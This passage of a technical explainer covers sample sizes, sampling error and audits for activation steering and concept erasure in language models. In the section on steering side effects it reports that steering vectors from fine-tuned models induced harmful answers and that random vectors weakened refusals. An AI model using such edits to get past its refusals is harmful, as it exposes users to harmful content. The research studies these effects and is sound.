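The map $A$ requires estimating two covariance matrices, which together have about 16.8 million distinct entries at $d=4{,}096$. If the source class has only 1,000 examples and one uses the pseudoinverse, $A$ deletes the part of a new activation that lies in the more than 3,000 dimensions outside the span of those examples. Shrinking both covariances toward the identity avoids this.

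With many examples the map is still much noisier than the mean difference. Suppose both classes have the identity as their true covariance, so that the correct edit is just to add $\delta$. With $n/2$ Gaussian examples per class and $n$ well above $d$, the estimated matrix is approximately

$$\hat A\approx I+\tfrac12\left(\hat\Sigma_1-\hat\Sigma_0\right).$$

Each off-diagonal entry has an error with variance $1/n$, so matching the covariances adds an average squared error of about $(d/n)\,T$, where $T$ is the total variance. The average squared error in the mean difference is $4T/n$, about 1,000 times smaller at this width. Even with 100 examples per dimension, the unnecessary covariance correction moves a typical activation by about a tenth of its distance from the mean.

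Linear-AcT avoids most of this error because it solves a separate transport problem for each coordinate, estimating only a scale and a shift. Under the same assumptions, estimating the scales adds about $2T/n$ to the squared error instead of $(d/n)\,T$. However, the method ignores correlations between coordinates.

Linear-AcT, which matches variances, had mixed results in tests by Xenos and colleagues. In Qwen3-8B, it scored higher than the mean difference on AxBench (0.58 against 0.41) and personality (81.6 against 77.2), but lower on emotion (50.9 against 61.9). In Gemma-2-9B, it did not beat the mean difference on any of the four benchmarks. These scores do not isolate the effect of matching variances, because Linear-AcT also edits several layers while the mean difference edits only one.

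## How does estimation error change what a model does?

After steering or concept erasure, the edited activation passes through the model's remaining layers, whose weights stay the same. Those layers respond to everything the edit adds or removes, including the part due to sampling error.

### From a noisy vector to a different output

An estimated mean difference is the true one plus an error, $\hat\delta=\delta+\varepsilon$. In thousands of dimensions, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are usually almost perpendicular. If $\hat\delta$ has a cosine of 0.9 with $\delta$, then $\delta$ is about 90% as long as $\hat\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or 44%, as long. Even at a cosine of 0.99, the error is about 14% as long as $\hat\delta$. Increasing the steering strength scales both parts by the same factor.

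Suppose a later layer responds to an unrelated property, such as formality, through a linear score $g^\top x$. Adding $\alpha\hat\delta$ changes this score by $\alpha g^\top\delta+\alpha g^\top\varepsilon$. With independent examples and classes of equal size, the error has covariance $4\Sigma_W/n$, so its contribution is typically

$$\frac{2\alpha}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma_W\,g}\,.$$

The last factor is the standard deviation of the score within a class. With 200 examples, sampling error typically shifts the score by 0.14 standard deviations at strength 1 and by 0.7 at strength 5. For a score chosen in advance, the size of this shift does not depend on the number of dimensions. But a model computes thousands of scores, and among 1,000 unrelated ones, about three would shift by more than three times the typical amount.

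The effect on the model's predictions as a whole grows faster with strength. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between predictions with and without the edit is zero at $\alpha=0$ and never negative, so for small edits it is roughly quadratic in $\alpha$. Averaged over samples, it is about

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\left[\delta^\top F\delta+\frac4n\,\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma_W)\right],$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, a $d$ by $d$ table of how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. The term with $\delta$ is the cost of steering with an exact vector, and the term with $4/n$ is the cost of sampling error.

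Sampling error follows the covariance of the activations, so it lies mostly in high-variance directions, which the model already uses heavily. A uniformly random vector spreads over all directions equally. The table compares the two at the same length, for $d=4{,}096$ and eigenvalues $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$

| Sensitivity of the predictions to a direction | Cost of sampling error relative to a random vector |
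|---|---|
| Proportional to its variance | 85 |
| Equal for all directions | 1 |
| Inversely proportional to its variance | 0.22 |

In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) assume that changing an activation along heavily used directions does more damage. They weight the squared change by the second-moment matrix of ordinary activations, which is a covariance computed without subtracting the mean. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this weighted change had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. But the edits they compared differed in strength, so any measure that grows with strength would also correlate with accuracy.

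A better test is their comparison of two edits that rotate activations towards the same steering direction, one minimising the weighted change and the other the plain distance. Averaged over strengths, accuracy under the two edits differed by at most 0.33 points in each of four models, so the weighting, though plausible, made little difference here.

Experiments have found different amounts of harm from random vectors. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, random directions changed behaviour scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, though this small control used a single random seed. But *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which random vectors weakened refusals. A random direction also changed some abstentions in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment. A uniformly random vector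 is a poor substitute for sampling error, because too little of its length lies in the high-variance directions.

### Concept left behind and other content disturbed

An inaccurate eraser can leave part of the concept behind. After a two-valued edit, the true gap between the class means is

$$\hat M\delta=(1-\hat q^\top\delta)\,\delta-(\hat q^\top\delta)\,\varepsilon .$$

The term in $\delta$ is a weaker copy of the original concept, and later layers respond to it as they did before. The term in $\varepsilon$ separates the classes along directions unrelated to the concept. A newly trained classifier can add up this separation over all $d$ directions. A frozen layer cannot, because its weights do not depend on the sample, so the classes differ by only about $2/\sqrt n$ standard deviations in any one of its scores.

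When there are more examples than dimensions, LEACE leaves on average a share $e/(D^2+e)$ of the original concept, where $e=4d/n$ as before. Mean projection leaves a share of about $4R/(n+4R)$. The table uses the earlier example in which $\delta$ lies along the 18th eigenvector, with $D=4$ and $R=10$.

| Examples | Share left by LEACE | Share left by mean projection | Accuracy of the best retrained linear classifier after either edit |
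|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 ($2d$) | 11% | 0.5% | 75% |
| 40,960 ($10d$) | 2.4% | 0.1% | 62% |
| 409,600 ($100d$) | 0.2% | 0.01% | 54% |

A retrained classifier recovers the concept equally well after LEACE and after mean projection, but LEACE leaves more of the concept for a frozen model to respond to, because $\hat q$ gives a lot of weight to low-variance directions and partly fits the error in $\hat\delta$ there. Shrinkage moves LEACE towards mean projection, so in this example it would reduce the concept's effect on a frozen model, though it does not help against a retrained classifier. If $\delta$ instead lies along an eigenvector with below-average variance, LEACE leaves less of the concept than mean projection does. These figures assume independent Gaussian examples, and nobody appears to have tested them on a frozen language model.

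Retraining a classifier after erasure can matter a good deal in practice. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT embeddings of biographies and measured how much a profession classifier's hit rate differed between men and women. The typical difference fell from 0.198 to 0.084 with the existing classifier, but rose to 0.158 when the classifier was retrained on the erased embeddings. Gender information that remains within each profession could explain this rise, even without sampling error.

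The edit can also distort how much of the concept later layers detect in a text, because the score $\hat q^\top x$ that sets the size of the edit includes unrelated content. For example, if text length affects the score, later layers receive representations of long texts that indicate too much or too little of the concept. Sampling error in the covariance increases the variance of this false signal by a factor of about $n/(n-d)$.

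### Editing every layer

Errors can add up when many layers are edited. If 32 layers each add an error of the same size to the output, the total is about 5.7 times a single error when the errors are independent, and 32 times when they are identical. Errors in neighbouring layers are probably similar, because all the estimates come from the same texts and each layer passes on much of its input unchanged.

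Each edit also changes the inputs to all later layers, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited model may fail when used together. Belrose and colleagues avoid this by fitting the erasers in sequence, which they call concept scrubbing:

1. Compute the inputs to the first layer for all fitting texts.
2. Fit LEACE on these activations and their labels.
3. Apply the eraser to the activations.
4. Run the layer on the edited activations, and repeat from step 2 with its outputs.

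Storing the activations of every text between layers took up to 500 GB. Recomputing them saves the space, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

Sequential fitting accounts for the effect of earlier edits but not for their sampling error. Each eraser makes the class means exactly equal on the fitting texts, so the data for the next eraser lack the gap between means that remains in new texts. If each layer were fitted on fresh texts, its data would include that gap, but this would need as many separate sets of texts as there are layers.

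The earlier LLaMA-7B figures for erasing part of speech came from concept scrubbing. The table shows the loss in bits per byte for all seven language models that Belrose and colleagues tested, along with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
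| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

LEACE and SAL used the same 4.2 million tokens for each model, so the difference between their results shows the effect of a less precise edit, not of a small sample.

In the two largest Pythia models, even LEACE did worse than a predictor based only on token frequencies, which has a loss of 2.66. Losing part of speech alone would probably not raise the loss that much, so the edits seem to have disrupted other computation too. A shortage of examples is an unlikely cause, because LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B have the same width of 4,096 and LEACE was fitted on the same number of tokens for both, but their losses afterward were 1.73 and 3.57.

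The random control is mild because 17 random directions out of 4,096 contain only about 0.4% of the variance on average. It shows that deleting 17 directions is harmless in itself, but the directions that LEACE deletes may contain much more variance, so the whole loss can't be attributed to the missing concept.

### INLP's extra deletions

Belrose and colleagues also erased 18 part-of-speech tags from one BERT layer at a time. INLP, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the directions it uses, removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions in 20 rounds, compared with 17 for LEACE. A classifier could still detect the tags after INLP.

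The two methods also lead to different conclusions about the model. LEACE had little effect on word prediction before layer 8 and its largest effect in layer 11, while INLP had its largest effect in layer 6. INLP's effect is hard to attribute to part of speech because the method removed hundreds of dimensions.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested this attribution with the random deletions mentioned earlier. The table compares BERT's accuracy at predicting words after those deletions with its accuracy after INLP. Before any edit, it was 94.1%.

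| Erased property | Dimensions INLP removed | After INLP | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |

Random deletion did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties, so INLP's damage is not evidence that BERT uses those two properties. The number of deletions exceeds or nearly equals BERT's width because later rounds can repeat directions already removed.

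Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the model the correct labels after erasure. Accuracy rose to 96.6–96.8% after mean projection or LEACE, but after INLP it reached only 87.1% for syntactic dependency and 92.2% for fine part of speech. INLP fell short on these two properties even though the test is lenient, since the labels helped enough to push accuracy above its original level.

These BERT results also show damage from an imprecise edit rather than a small sample. But sampling error can lead to the same kind of damage if someone mistakes the signal it leaves for more of the concept and keeps deleting, as Jin and colleagues warn.

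### Side effects of steering

A side effect can come from sampling error in the steering vector, from contrasted examples that differ in more than the concept, or from steering too hard.

Loss of fluency seems to depend mainly on steering strength. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that the target trait peaked at low to moderate strengths, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Their 200 examples per behaviour combined only five prompts for the trait and five against it with 20 questions each, so the effective sample would be about 69 if examples that share a prompt had a correlation of 0.1. At $R=10$, the estimated vector would then be about 26% too long, a small error compared with a twentyfold range of strengths.

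*CorrSteer* (2025) measures the share of answers that go from right to wrong, among those whose correctness changes under steering. It reports a high share for mean-difference steering and attributes this to editing dense activations instead of a few sparse features. A dense vector also has sampling error in every coordinate, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of density from the effect of sampling error.

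Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect on individual examples. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on two chat models, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. On several datasets, steering made the target answer less likely for almost half of the questions. The researchers suggest that small or poor datasets may be one reason steering does not work at all for some behaviours.

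As with Braun's vectors, sampling error is probably too small to explain the examples that steering pushed the wrong way. Most of the datasets had about 400 training pairs, more than Braun's 250, and one of the models was the Llama-2 chat model that Braun used, steered at the same layer. Every question also gets the same vector, with the same error, so opposite effects must come from how the model responds to different questions. In the datasets where steering worked worst, these effects often formed two clusters.

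Tan and colleagues found that part of the variation depended on whether the target answer was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No". They had split the training examples equally between these options, so any fixed difference between the answer tokens cancels from the mean, however many examples are used. The model was still easier to steer towards some options than others, and more data would not change that. If the options had been assigned at random, 400 pairs would typically leave 5% of the token difference in the vector. If that difference is ten times as long as $\delta$, the leftover part is half as long as $\delta$.

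*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* has the broadest measurements of untargeted behaviour, scoring 67 behaviours in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, and the median size was 0.20 to 0.25 on the four-point scale. With about 50 pairs of examples per vector and $R$ between 3 and 24, the error part would be 24% to 57% as long as the vector.

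The paper's reliability checks cannot rule out sampling error as the cause. They change the test prompts but reuse the same vectors, so an error in a vector has the same effect every time.

The pattern of side effects is better evidence. If the scores depend roughly linearly on activations, sampling error should make them vary together as they do in ordinary text. Without steering, the 67 scores had about 30 effective dimensions, a count of how many separate patterns carry comparable variance. The side effects of about 50 vectors made only of sampling error should then have roughly 19 effective dimensions, but the measured side effects had only about five. One pattern, elaborate answers versus terse ones, accounted for about 64% of their variance. Sampling error is therefore probably not the main cause, although it could explain individual side effects. Prompts that call for a behaviour may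 also call for longer answers, or the model may link the two.

Cao and colleagues studied a more serious side effect, harmful answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code and averaged the difference between the tuned and original models' activations on the same 6,000 prompts. Adding this vector to the original model produced coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks. Vectors from models tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers.

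With 6,000 prompts, the error part would reach 44% of the vector's length only if $R$ were about 1,400. The vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed on average, so the harmful component is part of the true mean difference, and using more prompts would only make its estimate more precise. Harmful answers became more common as steering strength rose but less common at the highest strengths, where the text broke down, so excess strength does not explain the result either.

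### Behaviour at different sample sizes

No published study appears to have varied the number of examples used to fit a steering vector or an eraser and measured the effect on a broad range of untargeted behaviours. Bas and Novak come closest for steering. With more examples, they could steer more strongly before quality collapsed, but they plot this for only one persona. In knowledge editing, Gupta and colleagues and Fang and colleagues varied the sample size and found that edits based on small samples damaged related facts. Those edits use an inverse covariance or a projector, so the results do not carry over directly to steering by adding a mean difference.

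For small edits, the formulas above predict that the effect of sampling error on an untargeted behaviour should vary in sign across vectors computed from separate samples and average about zero, with half the spread when $n$ is four times as large. A side effect that comes from the contrast itself should have the same sign and size in every sample. Such a study would need to give the vectors equal components along a reference estimate of $\delta$, rather than equal lengths, because scaling a noisy vector to a fixed length also shrinks its true part.

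## How can one tell whether a sample is large enough?

The required sample sizes depend on quantities such as $R$, the total variance divided by the squared signal, and $D$, the separation between the classes. Both are unknown for a new concept, but the examples already collected are enough to test an edit. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work.

### Compare two halves

Divide the texts at random into two halves with the same share of each class, compute the mean difference in each half, and let $c$ be the cosine between the two vectors. If the full sample's expected squared error is $E$, each half has an expected squared error of $2E$. The two errors are independent, so

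$$c\approx\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2+2E}.$$

Solving for $E$ gives the cosine between the full-sample vector and the true mean difference:

$$\cos(\hat\delta,\delta)\approx\sqrt{\frac{2c}{1+c}} .$$

At $c=0.8$ this is 0.94. When the angles are small, the angle between the full-sample vector and the true vector is about half the angle between the two half-sample vectors.

The expression under the root is the Spearman–Brown correction, which *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) applies to 1,000 random splits of survey respondents. A single split gives a noisy $c$, so it is better to average $2c/(1+c)$ over many splits before taking the root. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, show that for repeated brain recordings this gives nearly the same answer as estimating the noise variance and subtracting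 it. For a mean difference, the second approach needs no splitting:

$$\cos^2\approx 1-\frac{\hat T}{\|\hat\delta\|^2}\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_0}\right),$$

where $\hat T$ is the estimated total within-class variance. This version requires independent examples.

Maier and colleagues point out that noise shared by both halves makes the estimate too high. One should therefore split by text, not by token. Suppose 50 texts have the concept and 50 do not, each text has 1,000 tokens, the within-text correlation is 0.1, and $R=100$. The full-sample vector then has a cosine of 0.84 with the true vector. Splitting by text gives $c=0.55$, from which the formula returns 0.84. Splitting by token puts every text in both halves, which gives $c=0.995$ and an estimate of 0.999.

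The test can also mislead when the signal is weak. If the eigenvalues at $d=4{,}096$ are $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$, two vectors of pure noise typically have a cosine of about $\pm0.14$. The formula turns $+0.14$ into 0.50, which looks like a real signal. Repeating the test with shuffled labels shows how large $c$ gets by chance.

A high $c$ means that the estimate is precise, but it may still capture the wrong concept. Kuli's "happy" directions from separate groups of speakers agreed with each other barely more than with "surprise" (0.60 against 0.59). The same was true of "angry", whereas the margin for "sad" was 0.58. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) uses split halves only to check precision, and tests reproducibility with independently designed guides for the same gene. The equivalent test for steering would use a second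 set of prompts written by someone else.

Split halves also help when comparing two concepts, because noise lowers the cosine between their directions. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares this cosine with each direction's split-half cosine, rather than with 1, using halves that share no patients. If both directions have a split-half cosine of 0.65, and the cosine between one concept's direction from one half and the other concept's direction from the other half is 0.60, this corresponds to a true cosine of about $0.60/0.65=0.92$.

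The split-half formula underestimates how closely a covariance-adjusted direction computed without a ridge matches the true direction. If the true covariance is the identity and $\delta$ is known, the directions from the two halves have a cosine of about $1-2d/n$. At $n=4d$ the formula gives 0.82, while the full-sample direction has a cosine of 0.87 with the true one. At $n=2d$ each half has no more examples than dimensions, and the test can't be used to judge the full sample.

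### Refit at doubling sample sizes

A stable direction does not guarantee a good edit, so the next step is to refit the edit on, say, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 examples and test every version on the same held-out data. One should track the direction, the effect on the concept and the effect on unrelated behaviour separately, because they settle at different sample sizes. The table gives the earlier formulas' predictions for LEACE without a ridge when $d=4{,}096$, $R=10$ and $D=4$.

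| Examples | Cosine of $\hat\delta$ with $\delta$ | Collateral distortion relative to the minimum | Best linear classifier after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.996 | 5.5 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 1.7 | 73% |
| 20,000 | 0.999 | 1.26 | 67% |
| 40,000 | over 0.999 | 1.11 | 62% |
| 80,000 | over 0.999 | 1.05 | 59% |

The direction stabilizes with fewer examples than the table's first row lists, so someone who checked only the direction would stop too early. Collateral distortion levels off at around 40,000 examples, and the classifier's accuracy is still falling at 80,000.

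Many of these errors shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so twice the result at $2n$ minus the result at $n$ estimates the value with unlimited data. The distortions at 40,000 and 80,000 examples give $2\times1.05-1.11=0.99$, close to the true limit of 1. But near $n=d$ the distortion falls much faster than $1/n$, so the first two rows give an impossible value of $-2.1$. Accuracy must be converted to a squared separation, $(2\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}))^2$, before extrapolation.

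A score can stay noisy even as the concept vector behind it becomes more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau studied the share of examples for which a concept vector raises the predicted score of a class. The variance of the vector falls as $1/n$, but the variance of this share may not, because sensitivities close to zero keep switching sign. A continuous score, such as the average change in log-probability, avoids this problem.

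Off-target change is the hardest of the three to measure. Sadeghi and Becker measure the divergence between predictions on neutral text, which takes little compute but is incomplete. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses prompts designed to elicit each behaviour, because many behaviours do not show up on neutral text. Simple checks for broken text can also miss damage. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found settings in which detectors for loops and abnormal length flagged no degeneration, although lexical diversity had fallen to a third of its normal level.

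The two half-sample vectors can also help isolate the effect of sampling error on the model. Half their difference, $(\hat\delta_A-\hat\delta_B)/2$, contains none of the concept, because $\delta$ cancels, but it has the same covariance as the error in the full-sample vector. Adding it at the usual steering strength, without rescaling it, should produce side effects about as large as those sampling error typically causes. If the full-sample vector's side effects are much larger than these over many splits, they probably come from the contrast itself or from the steering strength. This argument is purely algebraic, and there seems to be no published test of it on a real model.

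A random vector approximates sampling error less well, and it can also do harm. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, random directions that distorted the activations as much as the real ones reduced lexical diversity by a third.

### Audit an eraser on three separate sets

An audit of an eraser needs three sets with no texts in common:

1. Fit the eraser on the first set.
2. Apply it to the second set and train a linear classifier to detect the concept there.
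3. Apply it to the third set and measure the classifier's accuracy.

The data used to fit the eraser cannot also be used to train or test the classifier, because fitting makes the class means equal on that data, and cross-validation on it can score below chance. The usage example for EleutherAI's *concept erasure* library trains a logistic regression on the same data as the eraser and checks that all the coefficients are close to zero. This is a good test of the code but does not show whether the erasure works on new data. In *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, Sharma and Khattar (2026) audited LEACE on 512-dimensional image features. A linear classifier scored about 51% on the fitting data and 59% to 60% on held-out data.

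The second and third sets, used to train and test the classifier, must also be large. A classifier trained on too little data misses signal that a better one would find. With 1,000 balanced test examples, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so 52% accuracy is no evidence of leakage. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.5 points. If the classifier's accuracy is 60% and the target is 55%, the eraser needs about four times as many examples, because the remaining squared separation falls as $1/n$.

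Training the classifier on shuffled labels shows the accuracy to expect by chance, including the effect of unequal class sizes. Fitting the eraser to shuffled labels, or deleting the same number of random directions, shows how much a model's behaviour changes when the edit targets no concept. For LEACE, both edits remove about the same variance on average. For mean projection, shuffled labels are the stricter control, because the direction fitted to them usually has much higher variance than a random one.

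An audit should also use more than one type of nonlinear classifier. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its eraser with three. On one benchmark, where always guessing the majority class scores 50.1%, a neural network reached 52.9%, a kernel method 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%.

The audit should also be repeated within each subgroup that matters. In He and colleagues' chest X-ray data, LEACE passed the overall comparison with chance despite the leakage within subgroups. Fitting LEACE on more data does not remove this leakage or the leakage that only nonlinear classifiers find.

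### Resample a subspace

For an edit that keeps or deletes several directions, the split-half test compares subspaces. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace from one half, and let the columns of $V$ do the same for the other half. The singular values of $U^\top V$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The largest angle corresponds to the direction on which the halves agree least. If this angle is small, the projection is reliable even when the individual eigenvectors are not.

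Refitting on separate halves of the sample is a useful check whenever the spectrum determines the size of the subspace. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), for example, use gaps between singular values and the effective rank to choose a subspace for steering Llama-3 8B towards Hindi or Spanish. The gaps are estimates, and refitting shows whether the same cut-off appears again. The check can be too strict, because a direction that barely stands out from the noise in the full sample may vanish in a half. It can also be falsely reassuring, because an attention sink produces a very stable direction unrelated to the concept.

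The bootstrap, which draws $n$ examples with replacement from the original $n$, is a poor substitute because it lowers the measured rank in two ways. The chance that a given example is never drawn is $(1-1/n)^n\approx0.37$, so a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Repeated examples also get extra weight, which concentrates the variance in fewer directions.

Nakamura counted 49 components in a late Qwen layer using the full sample, but 95% of the bootstrap counts fell between 34 and 38. A narrow bootstrap range can therefore exclude the full-sample count. In an earlier layer with five components, the bootstrap average was also five.

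In *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, El Karoui and Purdom (2016) found in simulations that the bootstrap was reliable for eigenvalues only when the leading ones were far above the rest. With 1,000 Gaussian examples whose true eigenvalues were all 1, it overestimated the variance of the largest sample eigenvalue by a factor of four at $d/n=0.1$ and by a factor of up to 60 at $d/n=0.5$.

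### Check the arithmetic

Rounding errors can look like a shortage of data. When Sharma and Khattar fitted LEACE in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, a classifier trained by gradient descent scored 51% on the fitting data, but a linear classifier with a closed-form solution scored 83% to 96% on the same features. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, the closed-form classifier also scored 51%. They explain that the single-precision fit leaves a tiny trace of the concept, which the closed-form solution can amplify. They changed the precision of the eraser and the classifier together, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes. They recommend fitting erasers in double precision and auditing them with a closed-form classifier.

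The *concept erasure* example takes its precision from the input data, so activations should be converted to double precision before the fit.

The condition number, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance divided by the smallest, shows how much precision the inverse needs. If the true eigenvalues run from 1 to $1/4{,}096$ and $n=2d$, the condition number of the sample covariance can reach about 140,000. Inverting such a matrix can lose about five digits of precision, which leaves about two in single precision. An unexpectedly large condition number when $n$ is well above $d$ suggests duplicate or strongly dependent examples.

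The last check is to vary the ridge. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) chooses it from 13 logarithmically spaced values by cross-validation within the fitting data, so the test data don't influence the choice. One can then refit with one tenth and ten times the chosen value. If the held-out results change a lot, the edit depends on small variances that the sample measures poorly. If they don't change, the ridge may be so small or so large that a tenfold change has no effect, so it should be expressed as a multiple of the average variance to show its relative size.

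A ridge may also look best by chance. Sadeghi and Becker chose theirs on one held-out set. They accepted it as better than the mean difference only if it steered at least 10% more strongly on a second set and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

### Sample sizes for activations of width 4,096

The table collects the earlier estimates for planning. The estimates assume roughly Gaussian examples and classes of equal size. They also assume independent examples, so token counts must first be converted to an effective number of examples. If only 5% of examples have the concept, the figures for the unpaired mean difference and the remaining linear signal are about five times as large. From the fourth row onwards, all requirements except the one for the tuned ridge grow in proportion to $d$.

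| Edit or quantity | Tolerance | Examples needed | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, pairs | Cosine 0.95 with the truth | 30 to 220 pairs | $R$ from 3 to 24, as estimated from Braun's data |
| Mean difference, unpaired | Cosine 0.95 with the truth | 370 to 3,700 | $R$ from 10 to 100 |
| LEACE, best ridge | Collateral distortion 1.4 times the minimum | 4,100 | Eigenvalues $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$; $\delta$ known and spread evenly over eigenvectors |
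| LEACE, no ridge | Collateral distortion twice the minimum | 8,200 | $\delta$ known |
| LEACE, no ridge | Collateral distortion 1.1 times the minimum | 45,000 | $\delta$ known |
| Covariance-adjusted direction, no ridge | Cosine 0.95 after true whitening | 42,000 | $\delta$ known |
| LEACE or mean projection | Best linear classifier at 60% on new data | 63,000 | $D=4$ |
| LEACE or mean projection | Best linear classifier at 55% on new data | 260,000 | $D=4$ |
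| Matching class covariances | Error a tenth of the typical distance from the mean | 410,000 | Both true covariances are the identity |
| Whitening | Variance of new data at most 10% too large in any direction | 1.9 million | None |
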